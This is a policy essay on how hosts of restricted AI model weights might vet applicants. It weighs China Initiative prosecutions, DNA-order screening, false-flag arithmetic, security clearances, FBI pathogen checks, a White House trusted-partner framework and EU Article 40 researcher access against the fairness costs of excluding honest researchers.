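The Justice Department prosecuted some cases of undisclosed ties under the China Initiative, which it launched in November 2018 to counter Chinese espionage and theft of intellectual property. CBS News' *Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out* reports that the people charged included more than two dozen researchers. Former officials told CBS that the prosecutions were meant to deter academics from hiding ties that China could use to obtain advanced technology.

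The results were poor. An *MIT Technology Review* analysis found at least 150 defendants in 77 cases by December 2021 (cited in The Daily Northwestern, 2025). About three-quarters of the cases had not produced a conviction by then, a share that would include pending cases. The department had also shifted its focus from espionage toward disclosure failures.

Some convictions were for clear economic espionage, as Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) acknowledges, while others were for what looked like minor paperwork offenses. Other prosecutions failed. Axios' *DOJ drops cases against 5 Chinese researchers* (2021) reports that the Justice Department dropped charges against five people it had accused of hiding ties to China's military. Thomas (2022), in *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*, describes the case of Franklin Tao, a University of Kansas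 chemist accused of defrauding two federal agencies by not disclosing a part-time job at a Chinese university. A judge acquitted him of fraud because the fraud law did not apply. Earlier that year, Thomas reported that a judge had dismissed all charges against the MIT engineer Gang Chen after prosecutors concluded they could not sustain them.

The US Department of Justice ended its China Initiative in 2022, but scrutiny has increased again. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) quotes Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, who sees a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers with links to China. Most of these investigations had not led to charges.

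The security argument does not depend on the program's conviction rate. A researcher with a second laboratory abroad has staff and equipment there and may owe results to an employer there. Unless the researcher discloses the laboratory, the host may not know to ask who works there or whether the file will be sent there. A host also doesn't need the proof of a crime that courts require, only enough doubt to prefer hosted access.

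The harm to scientists of Chinese descent is also well documented. They were involved in 90% of China Initiative cases, according to an *MIT Technology Review* figure cited in WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists*. In NIH's cases, 202 of the 273 scientists had reported their race as Asian. Valdez and colleagues attribute this high proportion to China's recruitment efforts, which probably explain much of it. But the figures don't include any undisclosed posts in other countries that went unnoticed because nobody was looking for them.

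*重启“中国行动计划”？* (张, 2026), an opinion piece in a Chinese state newspaper, cites research by Princeton, Harvard and MIT in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. That research found that departures of Chinese scientists from the United States rose 75% after the China Initiative began, with 2,621 leaving in 2021. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the subject, but the research comes from American universities. The pandemic and better jobs in China may explain part of the rise. Surveys that Thomas mentions also found widespread anxiety among researchers about the crackdown on undisclosed ties.

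A host can keep most of the security benefit by asking everyone the same disclosure questions and investigating answers that don't match the record. An applicant who conceals a post in Munich should get the same follow-up as one who conceals a post in Wuhan, though the host may weigh the two posts differently once it knows about them. Canada tells its universities that excluding people by ethnicity or country of origin is discriminatory and does not make a project more secure. Such exclusion also invites evasion, because a state that knows which applicants arouse suspicion can recruit someone else.

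### How DNA companies screen customers

Companies that make DNA to order have the most similar screening problem. Strangers ask them for products that are usually harmless but occasionally dangerous, and the companies cannot take them back after delivery. Carter and Butchello based their checks for biological AI models on these companies' screening.

A DNA synthesis company first checks whether the ordered sequence resembles a pathogen or toxin. If it does not, a basic check of the customer's institution is enough. For riskier orders, many firms require a biosafety officer's approval. This makes deception harder for a front organization, which would have to invent the officer too, and a careful company can check whether the officer has a history in the field.

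According to Feldman and colleagues, US guidance issued in 2024 on screening DNA orders covers both the sequence and the customer's identity, but a customer could order from abroad instead. Published tests have found weaknesses in DNA companies' screening, so hosts should treat it as a useful but unproven template.

Every order to a DNA company is different, so staff can ask why a plant laboratory wants part of a human virus. A host of model weights can't learn anything from the request itself, because everyone who requests a model gets the same file. The host has to rely on the project description instead, which is another reason to have someone who understands the research read it.

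Carter and Butchello write that decisions about customers ultimately depend on good-faith judgment. One interviewee wanted a human to review the information rather than automated checks. The rarity of front organizations supports this view, because when few applicants are fronts, automated checks can flag more legitimate applicants than real fronts.

### Why most flags will be wrong

Suppose 5,000 people request the weights and 10 of them represent front organizations. The host uses an automated screen that catches 80% of fronts and wrongly flags 5% of honest requesters. The screen flags eight of the 10 fronts, along with about 250 of the 4,990 honest people. Only eight of the 258 flags, or about 3%, are correct, and the screen misses two fronts.

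The screen is still useful, because it reduces 5,000 applications to 258 that need a closer check. But if the host refused everyone it flagged, it would turn away about 31 honest people for every front it stopped. For half the flags to be right, the screen could wrongly flag only eight of the 4,990 honest requesters, or 0.16%. The screen can't be that accurate when it relies on registers with missing entries and staff pages that are years out of date.

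The false flags also won't be spread evenly across groups. Suppose 1,000 of the honest requesters have Chinese names or past employers, and the screen's rules wrongly flag 200 of them, out of 250 false flags in total. That is one in five, compared with about one in 80 of the other honest requesters. The overall error rate of 5% doesn't show this difference, so the host should calculate the rate for each group.

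Only 4% of the cases NIH pursued turned up no violation, so its record looks far better. But NIH contacted institutions about only 273 of the 721 scientists in the allegations, and many of those cases began with a specific mismatch between two documents. A host could likewise use the screen to choose whose records to read, and question an applicant only when the records disagree.

### Review and appeals

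Spending an hour on each of the 258 flagged applications would take a reviewer about six and a half weeks and cost $15,480 at $60 an hour. Suppose the reviewer refuses 12 applicants, correctly refusing seven of the eight fronts and wrongly refusing five (2%) of the honest people. The review has saved 245 honest applications from refusal at about $63 each, but the five people wrongly refused still need a way to appeal.

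The host should tell flagged applicants which fact prompted the flag, such as a staff page in another country or a funder missing from the form, and ask for an explanation before deciding. It doesn't have to reveal how the screen works. A front organization might learn something from the question, but its explanation would still have to fit records it doesn't control.

Someone other than the first reviewer should hear the appeal, with a deadline of perhaps two weeks. The host can offer hosted access in the meantime so that an honest researcher can start work. If doubt remains after the appeal, the host should record it as unresolved and not report it to other hosts as misconduct.

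The host should also check some of the applications that the screen did not flag. Canada checks small random samples of funded grants, selected by application number so that personal information doesn't affect the choice. A host would have to check its sample before the applicants download the weights. In the example, a random sample of 200 of the 4,742 unflagged applications would have only about an 8% chance of including at least one of the two missed fronts. It would be better at finding undisclosed second posts, which are probably more common.

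## What would a full background investigation add?

A host can compare an applicant's disclosures with public records, but it can't read FBI files or question a former spouse. US government investigators can do both when someone needs a security clearance, which is permission to see classified information. Few private checks are nearly as thorough. A risk that remains after a top-secret investigation will almost certainly remain after any check a host can do by itself.

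### What investigators examine

Applicants first fill in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. It covers homes, jobs and schools, mostly over the past ten years, as well as relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, arrests, drug use and some mental health history. Deliberately giving a false answer is a federal crime, so applicants have a stronger reason to tell the truth than on a host's web form.

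Investigators then compare the answers with other sources. For a secret clearance they rely mostly on records, such as FBI and police files, credit reports, and replies from employers and schools. They interview the applicant only if something needs explaining. For a top-secret clearance they interview every applicant and also talk to supervisors, colleagues, neighbors and friends, and often to a former spouse. Some agencies add a polygraph test.

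A different official, the adjudicator, uses 13 guidelines to decide whether to grant the clearance. They cover matters such as foreign influence, finances, personal conduct and the handling of protected information. Adjudicators look for past wrongdoing and for anything that someone could use to pressure the applicant. Medical debts that the applicant disclosed and is paying off count for much less than hidden gambling debts, which could leave the applicant open to bribery or blackmail.

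A full background investigation is the only check that might uncover a private payment from abroad or a relative whom a foreign government could threaten. It also provides good evidence of identity and employment. But it doesn't show whether a project needs a copy of the weights.

### Price, waiting time and caseload

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) is responsible for 85% of federal clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025). The prices below, which DCSA (2025) set in a notice to other agencies, apply from October 1, 2026. The times are 2026 averages for defense contractor employees, reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances.

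| | Secret | Top secret |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the investigation | $455 | $5,890 |
| Price with adjudication, for the Defense Department | $735 | $6,240 |
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total time | 197 days | 243 days |

Interviews account for much of the difference in price. DCSA charges another $1,056 if a secret-level case needs an interview with the applicant. Required checks abroad add $990 at either level, so a top-secret investigation of a researcher who had lived overseas could cost $6,880.

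For 1,000 recipients, the basic price would be $455,000 at the secret level and $5.89 million at the top-secret level. Stripe's document and selfie check would cost $1,425 for the same number.

The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting reform, gives shorter times in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. It reports 60 days for high-risk cases, which include top secret, and 40 days for moderate-risk cases, which include secret. These figures cover only the investigation, leave out the slowest 10% of cases, and include applicants from across the government. GAO has found the government's data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight. A host would do better to plan around the longer averages. A freely downloadable model might catch up with the restricted one in the eight months that a top-secret clearance takes.

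DCSA's pending caseload also rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the quarter that ended in June. The council attributes the increase partly to a surge in requests from the military and other agencies and to follow-up work on people who already have clearances. A few hundred AI researchers would barely affect the total, but they would have to wait behind the cases already pending.

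The government reduces the effect of these delays by letting people start work after a preliminary decision, which is based on partial evidence such as a clean form and a fingerprint check. The council estimates that about 80% of vetted workers can start this way, though the estimate covers all federal vetting, not only clearances, and only about half of agencies supplied data. If investigators later find a problem, the agency can take away the employee's access. A host can't take back weights that someone has downloaded, so it would have to wait for the final decision.

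### Continuous vetting

Until the early 2020s, the government reinvestigated people with clearances every five or more years. It now enrolls them in continuous vetting, in which automated systems keep checking criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff to anything new. DCSA charges most agencies $6.95 per person a month, or $83.40 a year. It charges the Defense Department $7.90 a month because DCSA also handles the department's clearance decisions.

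DCSA monitors almost four million people, so even rare events produce a lot of work. Pending cases in which an alert required further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. About 984,000 of the people enrolled are contractor employees, according to ClearanceJobs. Contractors have complained to DCSA that it sets no deadline for resolving alerts. Some of their employees keep working in trusted positions while an alert is open, but can't move to a new project until DCSA closes it.

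Continuous vetting would add less for model weights than for classified work. If a recipient went bankrupt or was arrested a year after the download, the host could only refuse them the next model. The records it checks also wouldn't show that someone had copied the weights to a memory stick. The host would have to monitor the computer itself to notice that, which is possible on a shared university system but hardly possible on a researcher's own laptop.

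### A lighter check for people who handle pathogens

American law already requires a middle option for one group of scientists. Anyone who works with select agents, the pathogens and toxins the government considers most dangerous, needs a security risk assessment from the FBI. Congress created the requirement after the 2001 anthrax letters, and it now applies at universities, companies and government laboratories.

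The applicant's institution registers with the program and names the people who need access. Each person sends the FBI a short form and fingerprints, and the FBI searches criminal, immigration, terrorism and other databases. It does not interview anyone or review the person's finances. The process usually takes weeks, and approval lasts up to three years. The FBI does not charge the applicant, but a police station may charge for taking the fingerprints.

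The grounds for refusal come mostly from a list in federal law. They include:

- a conviction or pending charge for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- being a fugitive or an unlawful user of controlled drugs;
- involuntary commitment to a mental institution;
- a dishonorable discharge from the US military;
- being in the country illegally, or being a citizen of a country that the US lists as a state sponsor of terrorism, unless the person is a permanent US resident;
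- involvement with a terrorist group, or reasonable suspicion of being an agent of a foreign power.

The FBI handles several thousand of these assessments a year and refuses very few people, so a government check with narrow, published grounds for refusal can let nearly all working scientists through, including most foreign ones. The low refusal rate doesn't show how well the check works, because anyone with a conviction knows the rules and may not apply.

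For the most dangerous agents, such as the Ebola virus and anthrax, the institution must also assess each person's suitability before giving access and keep watching for warning signs afterward. This division of labor makes sense because the FBI can search databases the institution can't, while the institution can notice changes in behavior, such as someone starting to work alone at night. A similar arrangement for the riskiest model weights would cost far less than clearances, but it probably wouldn't have caught the Cleveland State professor who misused NIH's data.

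A host can't order this check for its applicants either. The FBI performs it because Congress requires it to, and Congress would have to pass a similar requirement for AI.

### Cleared people who leaked

Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, received a top-secret clearance in 2021. The next year he began posting classified information about the war in Ukraine and other subjects to friends on Discord, a chat service. He was arrested in April 2023, pleaded guilty, and received a 15-year sentence.

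Prosecutors later said that before he got the clearance, his high school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about weapons and make racial threats, and the local police had then refused him a firearms permit. In the fall of 2022, after he had started work, supervisors twice told him to stop looking into intelligence unrelated to his job, but he kept his access. At either point, the people who already had the information might have stopped him if they had made better decisions.

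Background investigations can also be incomplete. Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, copied a huge number of classified documents and gave them to journalists in 2013. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that year that a government review had found gaps in his 2011 reinvestigation. Investigators had not verified his account of a past security violation, and had learned little from anyone who knew him except his mother and girlfriend.

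The Justice Department accused USIS, the company that did the work, of passing off at least 665,000 unfinished background checks as complete between 2008 and 2012. USIS settled in 2015 by giving up at least $30 million in payments. A host that relied on clearances could not tell whether an investigation had been careful or hurried.

Even a thorough investigation might have cleared Snowden. He said he acted from conviction, and neither debt nor foreign money explains the leak. An investigation might also clear a researcher who believes that all model weights should be public, since such a person may have a spotless credit report and may not come to hold the belief until years after the interview.

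### How well do clearances predict behavior?

There is little good evidence on how much a full background investigation would add. The government doesn't give secrets to people it refuses to clear, so nobody can see how many of them would have leaked. Few cleared people leak, so a study would need an enormous sample. Anyone who leaks without being caught is also counted as a vetting success.

Most research on spies starts with known offenders. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), written for the Defense Department, covers 209 people. Research of this kind has found that many spies didn't plan to betray anything when they got their clearance, but did so later because of money trouble, resentment or a personal crisis. That is a good reason to check people again after approval. But a study of offenders doesn't show how many loyal employees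 had the same problems, so it can't be used to estimate how likely an applicant with those problems is to leak.

Some background investigations include a polygraph test. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, calculated how the test would perform on 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If examiners set the threshold to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people would also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 innocent people failed, eight of the spies would pass. The council assumed better accuracy than it thought polygraphs achieve in practice.

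A full investigation draws on much more than a polygraph, and it probably deters some people from applying. It is reasonable to think it lowers the risk of a leak, but nobody can reliably estimate by how much.

### Fewer recipients or better-vetted ones

Suppose, generously, that a top-secret investigation halves each recipient's chance of leaking the weights, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. With 1,000 recipients, the chance of at least one leak falls from 63% to 39%. The host could get the same reduction without investigations by approving 500 people instead of 1,000. Giving the other 500 hosted access instead of the weights would be a real loss to some of them, but it would save $5.89 million and eight months.

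RAND, an American research institute, gives AI companies similar advice in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. The report treats bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates as ways to steal weights, alongside hacking. It recommends programs to detect insider threats, and it also recommends reducing the number of people with access to the weights and keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. A restricted release conflicts with those last two measures, because every approved researcher adds a person with access and a copy. That is the main problem with releasing a model that a company would protect in this way, and vetting the recipients more thoroughly doesn't solve it.

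Hurel and colleagues, whose report draws on 39 experts, identify seven security risks in giving outside evaluators access to a model, including theft, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. A background investigation mainly helps with deliberate theft, because even someone with a perfect record can lose a password. The principles behind their proposed controls deal better with the other risks. These include giving people only the access they need, limiting how long they have it, and assuming that someone will eventually break in.

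Clearances were designed to work alongside controls on how people access secrets. People with a top-secret clearance usually read secret documents in guarded rooms where they can't bring a phone, and they need a work-related reason to see each one. A host that checked people to the same standard but let them keep the weights on an office computer would be copying the background check without the controls.

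### Why a host cannot order a clearance

DCSA sells investigations only to government agencies that have signed an agreement with it, so a private company can't buy one for an outside researcher. Contractors' employees get clearances because an agency needs them to do classified work, but restricted weights are not classified.

Clearances are also limited to US citizens. In rare cases the government gives a foreign national limited access to particular classified information, but only to meet a government need, which few AI projects could show. Requiring clearances would therefore exclude most of the world's AI researchers, however trustworthy they are.

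Some applicants will already have a security clearance from other work. A host could count a clearance in their favor if their employer's security office can confirm it, but shouldn't require one. The government cleared them for a different purpose, and it won't show the host what investigators found or tell the host about later alerts.

With the applicant's permission, a host could instead pay a commercial firm to search court records and confirm past jobs. This is much cheaper, but the firm has no access to intelligence files and can't make anyone talk. Or the host could give the weights to a national laboratory, where cleared staff could run experiments for outside researchers without giving them a copy.

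Anyone who collects this much information also has to protect it. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. Those records cover debts, drug use and foreign relatives, facts that a foreign intelligence service could use to pressure a researcher.

### The White House's trusted partners

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, is an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers of the most advanced models could give the government up to 30 days with a model before other "trusted partners" get early access. The government would also help developers choose those partners, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for the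 choice and does not mention background investigations of the partners' staff.

It also says it does not authorize mandatory licensing, but people disagree about how voluntary the system is. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited a source who said developers would need explicit government approval for their partners. A White House official denied this and told CNBC that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's earlier action against Anthropic's models works as a threat to every other developer. The center is a liberal think tank and a critic of the administration, but OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 fits its argument.

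Companies have little guidance on how to qualify. Axios reported in August that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who would count as a trusted partner, and whether foreign governments could. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) had already concluded that allied countries would qualify only in some cases. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America right now".

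The White House finalized its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials had shown the contents to large companies, which gave those companies an advantage. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of that preview and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text made public.

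The program is of limited use to a host with restricted weights. It selects organizations for early access, so a host learns nothing from the list about the employee who would download a file. Without published criteria, the host also can't tell whether the government chose a company because it is careful or because it runs a power grid. The framework also excludes open models.

The government seems to want safeguards beyond trusted staff when it handles these models itself. Axios reports that during the 30-day review, officials would limit which employees could use a model, store it in a high-security environment, and keep detailed logs of who had access. A host could ask a university to take the same measures without seeing anyone's credit report.

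## Who is wrongly shut out?

Requiring an American security clearance would exclude almost every researcher outside the United States. Ordinary checks, such as requiring a university email address, also exclude honest people, but the host is less likely to notice because those people may never apply. A host that counts only refusals will therefore underestimate how many people its rules exclude.

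| Who | Checks they may fail | What they can often offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | Institutional email, campus login, signing official | Papers or code, and a past collaborator who can confirm them |
| Staff at small or new universities | A list of recognized domains | Accreditation records, a grant, a call to the department |
| Researchers in countries with little ORCID or federated-login coverage | Trust markers, campus login | Papers in local journals, a video call |
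| People whose identity documents the software reads badly | Automated document check | A second document, a person who looks at the first one |
| Doctoral students and new postdocs | Publication record, vouching, rules that admit only senior staff | A thesis, a supervisor's account of their work |
| People who fear disclosing what they study | Project description, public list of recipients | A description that only the reviewer sees |

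Many people fall into several rows at once. A first-year doctoral student at a new university in Malawi might have no papers, no campus login, no confirmed job on ORCID and an email domain the host has never seen. A reviewer could mistake these for four independent warning signs, but they all follow from where she studies and how recently she started.

### Coverage by country

At the end of 2025, eduGAIN connected 83 login federations. Most cover a single country, so more than half the world's countries probably had no federation in eduGAIN. ORCID reports that 44% of active records worldwide have a trust marker, but the share may vary by country. A missing job confirmation may just mean that the researcher's university hasn't joined ORCID.

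Publication databases have a similar gap. In *Recalibrating the Scope of Scholarly Publishing*, Khanna, Ball, Alperin and Willinsky (2022) studied 25,671 journals that use Open Journal Systems, a free publishing program. About 80% were based in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Web of Science and Scopus, the two databases universities most often use to count papers, covered 1.2% and 5.7% of the journals. Only about 1% appeared on a leading list of predatory journals, which publish almost anything for a fee.

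A reviewer who can't find an applicant in Scopus should search more widely before concluding that the applicant has published nothing. The gap in Scopus's coverage probably matters less for AI researchers, who mostly publish at conferences and on arXiv, than for biologists.

Sometimes the law shuts people out by country, and no evidence about them can change that. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that a US directive barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models covered even the company's foreign employees. RUSI asks who sets such tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what recourse excluded people have. A host can't overrule an export order, but it can tell applicants that the order is the reason for their refusal, so they don't take it as a judgment on them.

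### What experts told NTI

The experts Carter and Butchello interviewed for NTI's framework worried about fairness as well as misuse. According to the framework, the usual measures of legitimacy often work against newer, poorer or unconventional organizations, particularly in the Global South. Several interviewees wanted criteria flexible enough to account for this.

These are expert opinions, and the interviews did not measure how many honest applicants any program had refused. Still, the opinions fit how the checks work. A reviewer has heard of Stanford and can find its staff pages in a minute, but may need several emails to learn as much about a three-year-old institute in Accra.

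One interviewee said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation. One interview isn't enough to establish how common this is. Other programs publish information about approved requests as a safeguard. NIH publishes the names and projects of approved researchers, and EU regulators publish an overview of each approved request for platform data. A virologist who studies a politically controversial pathogen might prefer not to apply under such a policy. The host still needs to know what the project is, but it can leave the description unpublished and promise not to share it with funders unless the law requires it.

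Carter and Butchello also report that some international users might find it difficult to take part in a platform run by a US national laboratory or another part of the government. Giving restricted weights to such a laboratory would solve some security problems, but it could cause a new group of people to stay away.

### An open letter to arXiv

An independent researcher's *Open Letter*, published in April 2026, describes an encounter with arXiv's endorsement rule for first-time authors, which allowed no exceptions. The researcher had complained to arXiv in January, asking six questions about how it governs the endorsement system. The researcher also proposed that arXiv instead hold a newcomer's paper as frozen or provisional and review it internally.

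The researcher then disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions" and that it had no list of potential endorsers beyond what is on its website. According to the letter, arXiv did not respond to the proposal.

The letter argues that arXiv's conduct conflicts with US disability law, which it says applies because Cornell University operates arXiv and receives federal money. This is one person's legal argument about one exchange, so it can't show how many others have had the same trouble. Still, someone with good work but no contacts faces a practical difficulty, because they have to approach strangers and can't improve their chances by doing better work.

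A provisional route would require mostly staff time from a preprint server. A host of restricted weights would risk much more if the route meant releasing the file, because no one can take back a download. The host could instead offer provisional hosted access and judge the request for a copy after seeing some of the applicant's work.

### Who counts as a researcher in EU law

The European Union has had to define a researcher for a similar purpose. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets outsiders study the risks that large online platforms create, such as interference in elections. According to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025), researchers can ask a platform for data that is already public on its site if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can protect the data and need it for their research. To get non-public data, they must become "vetted researchers",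 which also requires affiliation with a research organization and a commitment to publish the results free of charge.

The definition of a research organization comes from EU copyright law. It covers universities, research institutes and other bodies whose primary goal is research, or teaching that involves research, if they are nonprofit or have a recognized public-interest mission. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, note that this may exclude people at organizations that also do advocacy, who are more likely to study the social effects of technology. Quintais, in *What Is a 'Research Organisation' and Why It Matters*, points out that the same definition affects rights and duties in copyright and AI regulation, so an organization that doesn't meet it may lose more than access to platform data.

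CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights group, objected that civil society groups would struggle to qualify under a draft of the detailed rules because it was unclear what "scientific research" meant. These groups also often employ people on contracts that might not count as the "formal relationship" the draft required.

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most applications because most of the large platforms have their EU base there. Its *Article 40 DSA* (2025) defines research organizations fairly broadly, and they may include a civil society group that conducts scientific research mainly to support its public-interest mission. Someone with no affiliation still can't become a vetted researcher, however good their work is, but can use the public-data route.

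The rules are less restrictive about country and career stage. According to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, researchers based anywhere can in principle qualify if they study risks within the EU. The rules also set no minimum rank or number of papers, whereas NIH requires applicants for its genetic data to be at about professor level.

Before the non-public route opened, the regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, surveyed people who might use it. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) found that 82% of respondents worked at universities or other academic institutions and 12% at nongovernmental organizations. The other 6% were independent researchers, company staff and government employees. The survey can't show that few independent researchers want data, since people who know they don't qualify have little reason to answer it.

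### Refused despite a university post

Even full-time university researchers can fail to prove that they are researchers. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an application by two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 would work, and the team applied on the day the portal opened in October 2025.

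The Irish regulator refused the researchers' data request in February 2026. They had failed five of the seven conditions, including proof of vetted-researcher status, because their documents weren't in an official language of the authority making the decision. The regulator also wanted more information about their commercial independence, their security measures, why they needed data for the period they had requested, and how they would publish results without exposing personal data.

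Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame their own preparation and think that such sensitive data justifies strict safeguards. They now see the process as an application by an institution, led by a researcher. Applicants need help from the university's data protection officer, information security staff, data managers and lawyers from the start, and few researchers know all of these people. A large university already employs them, but a small college might have one person doing all four jobs, or nobody.

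A host that asks for thorough security plans will favor large universities unless it gives applicants a template. It should also accept documents in other languages and arrange the translation itself, since an employment contract in Portuguese is as strong evidence as one in English.

### Refusal rates

Few figures show how often access programs turn people away, and the available ones come from disputes. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that the social network X accepted 4.7% of researchers' requests for public data in May 2024. The figure comes from a European Commission decision that fined X €120 million, €40 million of it for obstructing researchers' access.

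The Commission found that X's rules were at fault for its low acceptance rate. X had rejected researchers from outside the EU, which the law doesn't allow for public data. The Commission also made clear that X couldn't refuse people merely for lacking an affiliation. Three part-time employees assessed the requests. X often asked applicants for more information about one point and then refused them over another. It sometimes took more than a month to reply but demanded answers within two weeks.

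The route for vetted researchers has been slower still. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that the Commission and national regulators met the platforms in May 2026 to prepare for the first requests. Four months later, regulators had not approved any application for non-public data, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. The notes also describe applications as open only to researchers at academic institutions, which is narrower than the Irish regulator's explanation. If specialists disagree about who is eligible, some eligible people will probably decide not to apply.

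The pages where Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face explain how to request access don't give refusal rates, so an outsider can't tell from them whether a program refuses 2% of independent researchers or 60%. A host could publish how many applications it receives and approves each year, broken down by type of institution, region and career stage. It should also count people who start the form but don't submit it, since they may have stopped at a question they couldn't answer.

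Harrington and Vermeulen, who reviewed six AI developers' hosted models in 2024, give another reason to want such figures. A developer that chooses its own researchers can favor work that suits its priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. An applicant who has criticized the company might be refused for it and never learn why. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that an independent body run access to the models. For restricted weights, an outside reviewer could at least hear appeals from applicants who believe the host refused them because of what they had published.

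### Do people outside institutions need the riskiest models?

There is a reasonable case that an organization that hosts dangerous biological models loses little by refusing people who have no institution. A model that redesigns viruses produces only designs, and testing them requires a laboratory, trained staff and biosafety oversight, which nearly always come with an employer. An honest applicant without any of these would have little use for the full model, while a dishonest one could pass it to someone with a laboratory.

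Some legitimate biological work needs only a computer, such as designing disguised sequences to test DNA companies' screening. Carter and Butchello mention one such study, but Microsoft and a biosecurity organization ran it, so it isn't evidence that unaffiliated people need such tools. The argument that they don't is fairly convincing for the highest-risk biological models.

The case for requiring an institutional address is much weaker in AI safety, where researchers can run experiments on rented computers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) had two lead authors, one of whom, Andy Arditi, gave his affiliation as "Independent". Thinking Machines cites the paper's finding about refusals as one that would have been impossible without the weights. A host that insisted on an institutional address would have turned Arditi away.

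The example has limits. Arditi's co-authors included researchers at ETH Zürich and MIT, so he could probably have found a sponsor. The team also used models that anyone could download. Independent researchers need restricted weights only to study something that freely available models don't do, such as a dangerous skill that only the more capable model has.

Security research also depends on outsiders. Many companies pay strangers who report flaws in their software, and some of these people are not employed in the field. Most of this work requires querying a capable model, which researchers can do without a copy of it. OpenAI can admit individuals to Daybreak Blue because the model stays on its servers.

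A host should therefore decide model by model whether to require an affiliation. The requirement blocks little legitimate research on a virus-design model, but much more on a language model that people want to study for hidden flaws.

### What each remedy gives up

Sponsorship by another institution, as in the *Know Your Scientist* proposal, reduces security only slightly because the host can still hold an organization accountable. The sponsor has less control over the researcher than over an employee because it can't dismiss them. The main weakness is that few institutions will volunteer. The staff time that Goanta and Iamnitchi describe is hard to justify for a stranger, and sponsors will tend to help people they already know. Hosts could pay a few research nonprofits to sponsor applicants who have no such contacts.

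Community membership is easier to obtain, but its value as evidence varies more. Carter and Butchello suggest that a platform built around a common funder or research collaboration could treat membership as evidence that a user is legitimate. This would help a small laboratory that a major vaccine funder supports, even if no reviewer has heard of its university. But membership in a society that admits anyone who pays a fee proves almost nothing, because a front organization could join. The host should count membership only if the group assessed the person's work before admitting them, and should ask the group to confirm what it assessed.

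Human review of unusual cases helps people in every row of the table above, but it also gives dishonest applicants a reason to claim that their case is unusual. The reviewer should accept different evidence but require just as much of it. For example, if an applicant has no institutional email address, the reviewer could call one of their former co-authors at a phone number the reviewer found independently.

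Human review also depends on stable staffing. In *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access* (June 2026), PhysioNet warned applicants that staffing changes would cause significant delays and asked them to use an institutional or educational email address to improve their chances of approval. This request is understandable when a small team is behind, but it puts the burden back on applicants who don't have such an address.

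Giving reasons for a refusal weakens security somewhat, because an impostor can use them to improve the next attempt, but the host can keep them short. "We could not confirm your employment" lets an honest applicant send a contract or suggest someone to call, while giving an impostor little new information. EU regulators must give reasons when they refuse to request data for a researcher, and the Dutch team learned from the reasons it received which five conditions to work on. Applicants to X had no such help, and Marsh and Seiling write that it is still unclear how a researcher should challenge a platform's unfounded refusal. Allowing appeals weakens security only slightly if a second reviewer applies the same standard to better evidence.

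Hosted access gives up the least security because the weights stay on the host's servers. It can also reach more people than a download, since many researchers lack the hardware or technical skill to run a large model. For work on a model's internal activity, the host could let researchers run their own code on the weights in a sandbox. EU regulators can already require this kind of arrangement for platform data. But some of the people hosted access is meant to help may find it unusable because their internet connection is unreliable. The host can also watch what researchers do, which will worry those who fear disclosure or plan to criticize the host.

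Suppose 210 people apply without the usual evidence, and 10 of them are dishonest. Suppose also that the reviewer can only grant or refuse a download, and approves 90% of the honest applicants and 20% of the dishonest ones. The weights go to 180 honest people and two dishonest ones, and 20 honest people get no access.

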